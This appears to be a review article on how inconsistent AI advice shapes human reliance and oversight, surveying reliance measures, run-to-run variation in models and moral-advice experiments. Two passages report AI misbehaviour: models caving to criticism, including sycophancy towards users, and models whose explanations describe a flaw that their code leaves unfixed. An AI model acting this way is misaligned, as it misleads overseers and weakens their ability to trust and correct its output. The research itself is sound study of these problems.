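# How Inconsistent AI Advice Affects Human Reliance and Oversight

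## How do researchers measure whether people use AI advice well?

AI systems now advise people who read medical images, assess loan applications, make forecasts or want help with a legal or personal question, and in most of these settings a person makes the final decision. This advice can be inconsistent, meaning that AI gives different answers to what is in substance the same question. One model may change its answer when someone asks again, rewords the question or returns to it later in a conversation, and two models may disagree from the start. Inconsistency matters most for overseers, who must accept, correct or reject an AI's output and are responsible for the result. An overseer might follow inconsistent advice when it is wrong (over-reliance), reject it when it is right (under-reliance), or keep asking until they get an answer they like. Psychologists and computer scientists have run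 many experiments on how people take advice, mostly short online tasks with members of the public, and nearly all of them draw on a small set of measures.

### Trust and reliance

Asking people how much they trust an AI is a poor way to learn what they do with its advice, because trust is an attitude towards an adviser, while reliance is the act of following the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank adviser. A client may distrust the adviser but still decide that following the recommendation is the best option available, while another may trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes a similar distinction, defining trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party.

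People's ratings of their own reliance on AI are only loosely related to their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI system's recommendations, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Older papers sometimes use the word "trust" to mean reliance. For example, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) counts how often people change their answer to match the AI's and calls the result a measure of trust.

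### First answer, advice, final answer

Most of the experiments use a design called the judge-adviser system, which psychologists developed to study advice between people. The participant acts as the judge, who answers a question alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer.

*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) describes a typical yes-or-no version. Participants recruited on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw 22 facts about a real speed date, such as the pair's ages and one partner's rating of the other's attractiveness. They predicted whether that partner wanted to see the other again. The screen then showed a machine-learning model's prediction and whether it matched theirs, and they submitted a final prediction. Each participant did this 30 times.

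Asking people for their own answer before they see the AI's advice lets researchers tell whether someone who ends up agreeing with the AI changed their mind or would have said the same thing anyway, as Schemmer and colleagues point out. A physician who drops a correct cancer diagnosis after wrong AI advice differs, both ethically and statistically, from one who would have missed the cancer unaided. This design has become close to standard. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used it. It fits oversight at work less well, because an overseer often opens a file with the AI's output already in it, which leaves no independent first answer to compare with.

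### Weight on advice

When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If a person first estimates 100, receives advice of 160 and settles on 120, they have moved 20 of a possible 60 units, which gives the advice a weight of 0.33. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully.

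Whether 0.33 is a good weight depends on how accurate the adviser is compared with the person. If the person's estimate and the advice are both right on average and their errors are independent, a final estimate that gives the advice weight w has an error variance of (1 − w)²P + w²A, where P is the person's error variance and A is the adviser's. This is smallest when w = P / (P + A). The best weight is therefore 0.5 for an equally accurate adviser, which is the benchmark in much of this research. A weight of 0.33 would be right for an adviser whose error variance is twice the person's. For an adviser that averages hundreds of independent estimates, the best weight is close to 1.

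The formula also becomes unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate, because the denominator is close to zero. If the first estimate is 100 and the advice is 102, someone who revises to 110 gets a weight of 5 and someone who revises to 99 gets −0.5, even if the advice influenced neither revision. If the advice is exactly 100, the weight is undefined. A single extreme weight can also distort an average. For example, nineteen rounds at 0.3 and one at 5 have a mean of 0.535.

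Researchers handle weights outside the range from 0 to 1 by truncating them. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, set every weight above 1 to 1 and every weight below 0 to 0. Others also drop rounds in which the gap between the person's first estimate and the advice falls below some threshold. Truncation hides people who moved away from the advice, and a threshold removes cases in which the AI roughly confirmed the person's view, where the advice may have raised their confidence without changing their estimate.

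### Agreement and switching

Yes-or-no tasks need other measures. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for four that recur throughout the literature:

- The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's answer.
- The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer.
- Relative AI reliance covers the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. It is the share in which the person adopted the correct advice.
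- Relative self-reliance covers the cases in which the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the correct answer.

Schemmer and colleagues introduced the last two, and later experiments, such as *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), have adopted their definitions. An invented example shows why they were needed. Three people judge the same 100 cases with the same AI. Each person's first answers are right in 70 cases, and the AI is right in 80. Each person disagrees with the AI on 30 cases, where the AI is right in 20 and the person in 10. They agree on the other 70, where both are right in 60 and both are wrong in 10.

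| | Person A | Person B | Person C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches when the AI is right (of 20) | 15 | 9 | 20 |
| Switches when the AI is wrong (of 10) | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreement fraction | 88% | 88% | 100% |
| Switch fraction | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Correct advice adopted after disagreement | 75% | 45% | 100% |
| Correct first answers kept against wrong advice | 70% | 10% | 0% |
| Final accuracy | 82% | 70% | 80% |

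A and B have the same agreement and switching rates, but A is more accurate than the AI, while B is only as accurate as with no AI. C agrees with everything and would let all of the AI's errors through. Most of the 88% agreement comes from the 70 cases in which the AI's advice matched what the person already thought. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* therefore treats switching as the stricter measure, because it requires a deliberate act.

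The example also separates how often people follow the AI from how well they tell good advice from bad, which a single rate combines. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) bases its measures on this separation. Someone who switched to the AI's answer in a random 60% of disagreements would adopt 12 of its 20 correct answers and give up 6 of their own 10, for a final accuracy of 76%. A's accuracy is higher than that because A can tell good advice from bad, and B's is lower.

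In a lie-detection experiment, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people who knew nothing about the AI's quality switched at rates of 22% with a low-quality AI, 24% with a medium-quality one and 25% with a high-quality one. These rates were statistically equivalent, even though switching was better justified when the AI was better. Once people knew the quality, they relied less on the two weaker systems and about as much as before on the best one. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) warns against treating the switching rate, a measure of behaviour, as a measure of welfare.

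Comparing figures between papers takes care because the denominators differ. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* divides switches by all decisions, which would turn person A's 60% into 18%. Figures for "over-reliance" are even harder to compare. According to Raees and Papangelis, 10 of their 22 studies counted anyone who ended with the AI's wrong answer as over-relying, including people who had given that answer before seeing the advice. Another 10 used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which leaves out cases where the person initially agreed with the AI. Person A accepts wrong advice in 13 of 20 cases (65%) under the first definition and 3 of 10 (30%) under the second. The second figure better reflects how the AI affected the person's judgement, while the first may be closer to what an employer cares about, which is how many of the AI's errors get through.

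Scoring well on both of Schemmer and colleagues' measures also requires that a person could, in principle, recognise the AI's errors. If the errors are random, Schemmer and colleagues note, nobody can tell good advice from bad, and the best policy is always to follow whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the AI. Run-to-run variation, in which the same model answers exactly the same input differently, may make errors more like random ones for anyone who sees only one answer.

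### Discounting, aversion and appreciation

The oldest finding in this field is that people discount advice from other people in favour of their own view. The usual reference is Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000). Logg and colleagues report that people typically give advice a weight of 30 to 35%, although 50% would give more accurate answers. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. Another is that they are overconfident.

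Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let participants choose between using an algorithm's forecasts and a human's, often their own. Participants who had seen the algorithm make mistakes chose it less often, even though it was more accurate on average, and they were more forgiving of human mistakes. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Many later papers cite the result as if it showed a general dislike of algorithms.

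Logg and colleagues then found the reverse. They gave all participants the same numerical advice and changed only its label. In one experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph and received the advice "163 pounds" (he weighed 164). Participants gave this advice an average weight of 0.45 when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from other people. The figures were 0.37 and 0.21 for forecasts of a song's chart position, and 0.38 and 0.26 for predictions of romantic attraction. When the team asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, on average they expected participants to give more weight to the advice labeled as human.

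These findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Discounting is about how people weigh an adviser against themselves, and appreciation is about how they weigh one outside adviser against another. A weight of 0.45 is higher than 0.30 but still too low for good advice. Logg and colleagues show both effects in a further experiment, in which the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the algorithm a weight of 0.34 and the single person 0.24. The best weights would have been about 1 and 0.5, so participants preferred the algorithm but underused its advice by far more than they underused the person's.

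Aversion also depends on whether people have already seen the algorithm perform. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups, who had not, preferred the algorithm or were indifferent. When Logg and colleagues repeated that control condition, 66% chose the algorithm's estimate over their own, and 88% chose it over another participant's.

*Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) found both tendencies in a series of experiments with 1,500 participants, who estimated the number of people in photographs of crowds. The first experiment gave everyone correct advice, labelled as either the output of an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 people. The algorithm label raised the weight participants gave the advice by 0.108, and by a further 0.036 on hard photographs. In the third experiment, half the advice was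 twice the true number. Bad advice lowered the weight by about 0.11 under the crowd label and by more than 0.14 under the algorithm label. People started out more willing to follow the algorithm, but penalised it more when its advice looked wrong. The extra penalty was small, and it reflects only the errors participants noticed, because nobody told them which advice was bad.

It is much less certain how far any of this describes overseers. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay participants, and seven simulated the AI. The best evidence on professionals in this group is Logg and colleagues' comparison of 70 people who worked in US national security with 301 lay participants. The professionals heavily discounted advice from every source and showed no preference for the algorithm, and their forecasts with algorithmic advice were less accurate than the lay group's.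 The accuracy result rests on only three events, and the advice for one of them was badly off, so it is weak evidence that experts forecast worse because they discount advice. The finding that professionals gave advice little weight rests on more evidence, and it suggests that lay experiments may overstate how readily experienced people follow AI.

### How precise is a weight?

Averages such as 0.45 and 0.30 are often less reliable than they look. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) ran a forecasting game in which 69 participants played city managers as part of a university course assignment. Participants forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a municipal grant programme, saw a recommendation and then revised their forecasts. The recommendation was labelled as coming from enterprise AI (the city's own decision-support system), personal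 AI (the participant's own outside assistant) or a human expert. The experimenters had fixed every number in advance, so no live AI took part. Each participant had two rounds with each source alone.

| Advice source | Pooled weight (95% interval) | Average of participants' weights |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) | 0.44 |

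The two columns summarise the same rounds but rank the sources in opposite orders. The second column gives the weight on advice defined above, averaged within each participant and then across participants. The first comes from fitting a single weight to all rounds at once by least squares, which in effect counts each round in proportion to the square of the gap between first forecast and advice. For example, if one round has a gap of 10 and a weight of 0.2, and another has a gap of 100 and a weight of 0.6, the plain average is 0.4, but the pooled figure is 0.596 because the second round counts a hundred times as much. The enterprise figure must reflect a similar pattern, in which people moved proportionally further when the advice was far from their first forecast. Truncation hardly mattered by comparison. When Liu and Sinchaisri tried several gap thresholds, with and without capping the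 weights at 0 and 1, no average moved by more than about 0.03.

The evidence for both rankings is weak. The intervals overlap almost entirely, and pairwise tests on the participants' averages found no significant difference between any two sources. Adding five participants excluded from the main analysis moved the enterprise weight from 0.65 to 0.70. Everyone also saw the sources in the same order and on different tasks, so even a clear difference could have come from the tasks. An interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of participants, so narrowing the enterprise interval from 0.37 to 0.10 would take about 950 people. With about 5,000 observations in their first experiment, Bogert and colleagues got an interval of that width (0.058 to 0.158) around the effect of their label.

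In two further rounds, participants saw both AI recommendations together. The fitted weights were 0.35 on their own first forecast, 0.37 on enterprise AI and 0.28 on personal AI. If those estimates hold, adding a second adviser reduced the weight people gave the first but not the weight they gave their own forecast.

In later rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They obtained it in 50.7% of rounds with a four-character code and 24.6% with a ten-character code, partly because many attempts failed. Across ten such rounds, 20 of the 69 participants never saw the advice and three saw it every time. Weight on advice can't capture this difference between people, because it can only be calculated when someone has read the advice.

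## Why does AI advice vary, and how often?

Many of the experiments above used advice researchers had fixed in advance, so everyone got the same recommendation. AI systems in actual use are less consistent. On short questions with a fixed set of answers, 2026 models usually give the same answer each time, but the content of their longer analyses often changes. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as rebooking a flight, may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

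*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a November test of how reliably models answer repeated questions, ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ninth and the older Fable 5.1 fourteenth. Reliability also depends on how much a model reasons before it answers. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 both did at least as well on every measure at a high reasoning setting as at a low one.

A model's consistency can also depend on how people reach it. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared repeated runs in the chat window with runs through the programming interface that developers use. For GPT 5.4 Thinking, agreement between runs on MMLU, a set of exam-style multiple-choice questions, was 97.6% through the programming interface and 90.7% in chat. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, the figures were 95.9%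 and 77.5%. Not every comparison showed a gap, and Claude Opus scored 100% both ways on a set of science questions. Still, researchers usually test models through the programming interface, so their results may understate the inconsistency people see in chat.

### Two measures of consistency

To measure run-to-run variation, researchers ask a model the same question several times. They then report either the share of questions that got the same answer every time or the average agreement between pairs of runs. These measures can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose each model answers ten yes-or-no questions five times:

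| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with five identical answers | 7 | 6 |
| Questions split four to one | 0 | 4 |
| Questions split three to two | 3 | 0 |
| Share answered identically | 70% | 60% |
| Average agreement between pairs of runs | 82% | 84% |

Five runs make ten pairs. Six pairs agree when the runs split four to one, and four agree when they split three to two, so the few questions where A's answers split lower A's score more on the second measure.

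The share of questions answered identically in every run also falls as the number of runs grows. If a model gives its usual answer to a yes-or-no question 95% of the time, three runs will all match about 86% of the time, but ten runs will all match only about 60% of the time. Pairwise agreement, the chance that any two runs match, stays at 90.5% however many runs there are, and is the better guide to whether two colleagues who each ask once will get the same answer.

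The two measures also differ in real data. In *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), GPT-5-mini played many invented respondents, answering survey questions three times as each one. On average, 70.5% of pairs of answers were identical, but all three answers matched in only 57.9% of cases. These figures imply that only two of the three answers matched in about 38% of cases, and that all three differed in about 4%.

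Models also differ in how consistently they answer on similar tasks. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when answers always match and 0 when they match no more than expected by chance. Over ten identical runs on two survey questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.97 and 0.98. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one question and 0.77 on the other.

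### Changed wording, changed details and changed conclusions

Two answers can recommend the same thing without sharing a sentence. *Ask Again* (2026) put each question to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity many times, collecting about 20,000 answers from each. Fewer than one pair of answers in a thousand matched word for word. But the lists of items in ChatGPT's answers were very similar, with an average overlap of about 0.95, where 1 means identical lists in the same order. Gemini's lists overlapped much less, at about 0.69.

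AI explanations vary more than factual answers. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered the same 44 questions about one scientific paper eight times. The average similarity between runs was 0.921 for factual questions, such as the paper's publication reference, and 0.551 for questions that asked for a justification. These scores compare whole texts, so harmless rephrasing may lower them, and they can stay high even when a changed word such as "not" reverses the conclusion.

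Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, avoid this problem by measuring different kinds of change separately. They gave eight models the same 100 customer-support records and asked each model three questions, ten times each. One question asked for the top five reasons why customers gave feedback. After matching themes that meant the same thing, they compared which themes appeared, in what order, with what counts and with which example records. For two lists of K₁ and K₂ themes with M in common, the change in themes is:

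theme churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

Two lists of five themes that have two in common have a churn of 0.6. Claude Fable 5, the most stable model that returned enough valid answers, averaged 0.616, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.877. Themes that appeared in both of Fable's answers kept their order, and their counts differed by about 12%. A different set of themes gives a manager a different conclusion about what to fix first, which matters more than a new example record.

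Measured churn depends on how strictly the researchers match themes. In a second set of runs, Fable's churn was 0.552 under the main rule, 0.357 under a looser one and 0.812 under a stricter one. Storing the categories in advance reduced churn much more than changing the instructions did. With Claude Opus 4.8 and 1,000 records, churn was 0.765 when the model regrouped the records each time and 0.104 when it looked them up in a fixed classification.

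### How consistent are AI agents?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on 15 models five times on each task. Some tasks involved customer service for an airline, and others required web searches and work with files. They scored an agent's outcome consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its attempts that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if three times out of five.

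Average scores on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results page, range from 0.55 to 0.87, but these are not shares of tasks. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 0.829 on the airline tasks, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. With five runs per task, that score means the agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others on between 18% and 27% of tasks. An early version of the paper reported lower scores because a mistake in the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results.

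Over two years of new models, accuracy has risen much faster than consistency, and smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem, so their runs can differ more.

### Where the variation comes from

**Random sampling and numerical effects.** A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. It assigns a score to every possible next token, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours tokens with higher scores. In a draw between two tokens with scores one point apart, the higher-scoring token has a 73% chance at a temperature of 1 and a 99.3% chance at 0.2. Each token affects all those after it, so an early "yes" instead of "no" can lead to a different argument as well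 as a different verdict.

Answers vary even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the top-scoring token. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can depend on how the hardware schedules its work and how many other users' requests it is processing. A tiny difference is enough to change the answer when two tokens are almost tied. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it and still found the inconsistency described above. They note that reasoning models do not let users set the temperature.

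A reworded question is a different input, so the model assigns different probabilities to possible answers even if a person would see no change in meaning. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separates stability across repeated runs of one prompt from stability across prompts that differ in irrelevant details. Measuring the effect of wording requires a baseline for how often answers change when the wording stays the same. For GPT-5-mini in the survey study, that baseline was 29.5% of pairs.

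Evidence is mixed on how much rewording a prompt changes a model's answers. Rabanser and colleagues rewrote task instructions with the kinds of typos and abbreviations real users write. Most leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on the web-search tasks, where a slightly different reading can start a different line of search. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) found no extra variation from rewording 15 questions about bird flu. GPT-5's answers were more similar across rewordings designed to prompt step-by-step reasoning (0.962) than across repeats of one prompt (0.932). Gemini's similarity was about 0.97 in both cases.

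**User history and context.** Chat systems usually pass the earlier conversation to the model along with the new question, and some add saved notes about the user. The model may therefore receive quite different inputs from two people who type the same sentence. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites research in which answers became less consistent as conversations went on.

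In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI agents run about 5,000 analyses of three datasets, each with a fixed hypothesis to test. Conclusions often reversed between runs, even among analyses that passed a check for methodological errors. Conclusions also depended on the instructions. Agents told to look aggressively for supporting results backed the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the dataset, than agents told it was implausible. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect. A user's history is probably closer to such a description than to an instruction to find support, so it may affect advice less than the largest gaps suggest.

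**Giving way when challenged.** A model may also change its answer because someone disagrees with it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. Gemma chose between two possible latitudes for each of 2,000 cities. The researchers then told it about a fictitious second language model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. They said this model had given the same answer or the opposite one, or they withheld its answer. They also hid Gemma's own first answer from it half the time.

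When its first answer was visible, Gemma never changed it unless the adviser disagreed, and it switched in 39% of the cases where the adviser did. When its first answer was hidden, it switched in 85% of those cases. Probability theory gives a standard for how much it should have moved. If a model is 80% confident in one answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other, its confidence should fall to:

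(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

Gemma should therefore keep its answer. With that answer hidden, Gemma usually switched when such an adviser disagreed, unless its initial confidence was above about 0.96. Even an adviser with 50% accuracy, no better than a coin toss, usually changed Gemma's answer when Gemma's confidence was below 0.77. On average, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have when the first answer was hidden and twice as far when it was visible. Supporting advice moved it by roughly the right amount.

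Kumaran and colleagues found the same two tendencies in GPT-4o. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The challenge also came from a supposed AI adviser, whereas an objection from a user may trigger sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or side with what they already believe. If current models behave similarly, an overseer who objects to an answer and gets a reversal learns little about which answer is right.

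**Different models and versions.** Models from different companies are trained differently, and each new version can change the answers again. Users may not notice when the version changes. In *Ask Again*, the model label changed partway through 101 of 1,200 sets of repeated questions, nearly all of them on Gemini. Those changes do not explain why Gemini's lists varied, because answers with different labels were slightly more alike than answers with the same label.

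### Consistently wrong

Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how much its answers vary, but not whether they are correct. If training has left the model with a 99% chance of giving a particular wrong answer, ten runs will usually all give that answer.

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) took 719 hypotheses from business journals and asked ChatGPT ten times, with an identical prompt, whether each was true. They then compared the answers with the published findings. They used GPT-3.5 in 2024 and GPT-5 mini in 2025, both of which are now old.

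| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Same answer all ten times | 80.2% | 86.8% |
| Mixed answers | 19.8% | 13.2% |

The 2025 model gave identical answers for 86.8% of the hypotheses and got 73% right every time. *Artificial intelligence struggles to consistently evaluate scientific facts* (Petrova, 2026) mistakenly reports 73% as the share with identical answers.

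About 20% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong, and 13.9 of those 20 percentage points came from hypotheses it got wrong every time. Someone who asked the same question ten times and looked for disagreement would therefore have had no warning of roughly 70% of the errors. Many of these errors came from the model's tendency to answer "true". When the published research had not supported a hypothesis, the model was right only 16.4% of the time.

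Newer models can also repeat a mistake. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target*, asked 11 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, to write code for predicting risk. In the child-welfare task, the code had to predict what would happen to a child if the authorities did not intervene. Past records include children helped by an intervention, so code that learns from all the records can underestimate the risk to similar children. One solution is to learn only from cases without an intervention.

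Without a hint in the prompt, the six models tested first never addressed this problem in the child-welfare task or a similar healthcare task. Five newer models addressed it in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. When the prompt described the intervention and how people would use the predictions, the newer models almost always wrote suitable code. Without that description, 57% of their child-welfare responses mentioned the problem in the explanation but did not fix it in the code, so an overseer who read only the explanation could easily have approved the faulty code.

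## What happens when people see only one of several possible answers?

Someone who asks an AI a question once usually can't tell that a colleague got a different answer to the same question. The inconsistency can still affect decisions if people move towards whichever answer they happen to see.

### The trolley experiment

The best-known test is *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023). Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the researchers asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They worded the question in several ways and started a new conversation each time. ChatGPT sometimes gave arguments for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They kept three answers of each kind and showed them to US residents in a five-minute online experiment.

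Each participant considered a runaway trolley that was about to kill five people. In the "switch" dilemma, someone could divert it to a track where it would kill one person. In the "bridge" dilemma, the only way to stop it was to push a large stranger off a bridge. Participants read one of the six answers, attributed either to ChatGPT, described as "an AI-powered chatbot", or to a moral adviser, and then said whether the sacrifice was right. Nobody answered before reading the advice, so the evidence comes from comparing groups who read opposite advice.

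Advice shifted judgments in both dilemmas and under both labels. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), a follow-up by the same team, gives the percentages for the bridge dilemma. When the advice was labeled as ChatGPT's, 63% approved of pushing the stranger after reading an argument for it, and 25% after reading one against it. Under the moral adviser label, the figures were 72% and 17%. The 2023 paper describes the two labels' effects as almost the same, but the gap was 38 points under the ChatGPT label and 55 under the other, and this difference only just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). In the switch dilemma, the label made no detectable difference.

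Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. This figure alone doesn't prove that people underestimate the influence of advice. A 38-point gap between two groups requires an average shift of only 19 points in each, so the 20% who admitted being influenced could in principle account for the whole gap. The judgments participants said they would have made without advice are better evidence. If the people who were swayed had known it, these judgments would have been similar whichever advice they had read, but they differed in every comparison. Participants also thought others were easier to sway, estimating that only 67% would have made the same judgment without advice.

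### The excluded participants

Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only 767, because they excluded the 59% who could not correctly identify both the adviser and the direction of the advice in questions at the end. They had registered this rule in advance, and it makes sense for measuring the effect of advice that people have taken in. But many real users skim advice too. If the advice had no effect on the people they excluded, the average effect on all participants in the bridge dilemma would have been about 16 points under the ChatGPT label rather than 38.

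The exclusion could also have created part of the effect, because the questions came after the judgment. Someone who had barely read the advice might have assumed that it matched their own view, and would then have passed the check only if it did. Suppose that advice influences nobody, that half of all people approve of the sacrifice, and that half of each group remembers the advice while the other half names their own view instead. Of 100 people who saw advice for the sacrifice, the check keeps the 50 who remember it, 25 of whom approve. It also keeps 25 who don't remember it but approve, because their own view happens to match the advice. Two thirds of those who remain approve, compared with one third in the group that saw the opposite advice, a gap of about 33 points without any influence. These people would also truthfully say that they would have judged the same way without advice.

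That example is deliberately extreme, and there is no direct evidence that this happened. But it is a reason to give more weight to experiments that keep every participant.

### Would the same thing happen with newer models?

Krügel and colleagues noted in their 2025 paper that versions of ChatGPT newer than the one from December 2022 no longer took sides on the dilemma. But the answers OpenAI's models give still depend on how and when someone asks. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) asked GPT-4o "Should I pull the lever?" and got a yes 41.5% of the time. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) sent the same prompt to the same version of the model and got a yes 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% on 14 March. Many of the other responses were refusals or gave no clear answer. When Himmelreich asked whether pulling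 the lever was "morally permissible", GPT-4o said yes 99% of the time.

GPT-4o is also old now. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) tested models on judging whether an argument was persuasive, and GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict in all three runs for 89.8% of cases. Directly opposite answers to a short question are therefore probably rarer than in 2022. The finding about people may be less outdated, since participants read fixed texts and any model that gives one-sided advice could have a similar effect. However, people have had four more years of experience with chatbots.

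Users may not discover on their own that an AI's advice is inconsistent. In a preprint of the 2023 study *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel and colleagues accept that people become more careful after seeing an AI make a mistake, but doubt that repeated use will reveal its contradictions.

### Decisions that advice did not move

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, extended the experiment to choices about money and surgeons in two studies in Japan. In the first, 111 people made the decisions without advice. In the second, 1,814 others each faced one decision and received advice for one of the two options, from either ChatGPT or an expert. Ikeda had asked GPT-4 to argue for each option, and chose arguments that eight students had rated as similarly persuasive. Ikeda therefore requested the contradictory advice, whereas in the trolley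 experiment ChatGPT had contradicted itself without being asked to.

| Decision | Choices without advice | Effect of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley to kill one and save five | 50.5% approved | Moved people in both directions |
| Push a stranger off the bridge to save five | 22.5% approved | No significant effect |
| Take ¥90,000 now or ¥100,000 in a year | 50.5% took the money now | Moved people, except when ChatGPT recommended taking the money now |
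| Choose a male surgeon with 20 years' experience or a female surgeon with 30 | 21.6% chose the man | Advice for the man moved people; advice for the woman did little |

Advice for the female surgeon may have had little effect partly because 78% of people already preferred her, which left few to persuade. That can't explain the bridge result, because most people disapproved of pushing the stranger, which left many whom advice in favour could have persuaded. Ikeda suggests that logical arguments have little effect on decisions driven by negative emotions, and that Japanese participants may be especially resistant to such arguments.

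The exclusions in the American study are another possible explanation. Ikeda reported no comparable memory check, and with about 113 people per group, a 38-point gap would have been easy to detect. The two studies also used different texts and populations, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right. Both found an effect in the switch dilemma, so that result is more secure.

Comparisons with the group that received no advice need some caution. That group answered a separate survey a few weeks earlier, along with several other questionnaires, and Ikeda did not randomly assign people to the two studies. Comparisons between groups that received opposite advice are more reliable.

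Ikeda also found that trust in AI did not predict whether people said the advice had changed their answer. People who find decisions hard and tend to reconsider them were somewhat more likely to report a change. For ChatGPT's advice, each extra point on a seven-point scale of this tendency raised the odds by about 35%. But these reports rely on people knowing what they would have chosen without advice, and the trolley experiment gives reason to doubt that they do.

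### Advice with and without reasons

Chatbots usually give reasons for their advice, so people might be responding to good arguments rather than simply following the recommendation. In their 2025 experiment, Krügel and colleagues gave some people advice with reasons and others only the recommendation. With reasons, 70% favoured the sacrifice after advice for it and 27% after advice against it. Without reasons, the figures were 77% and 23%. Advice without reasons influenced people at least as much, and this was also true when the advice was attributed to a moral adviser. Krügel and colleagues conclude that advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma. They analysed 1,269 people but did not report how many they recruited, so exclusions may have affected these figures as well.

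In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) criticised the trolley design because people rarely face such choices. They used everyday conflicts between self-interest and helping others instead, and in two of their three studies participants interacted with a real language model. Advice with good reasons was again no more persuasive than advice with no reasons, while patently absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. The model's earlier performance made no difference, even when its previous advice had been inappropriate and rambling. People seem to check whether each answer is good enough, without much regard for its source. This check offers little protection against hidden inconsistency when both possible answers sound sensible.

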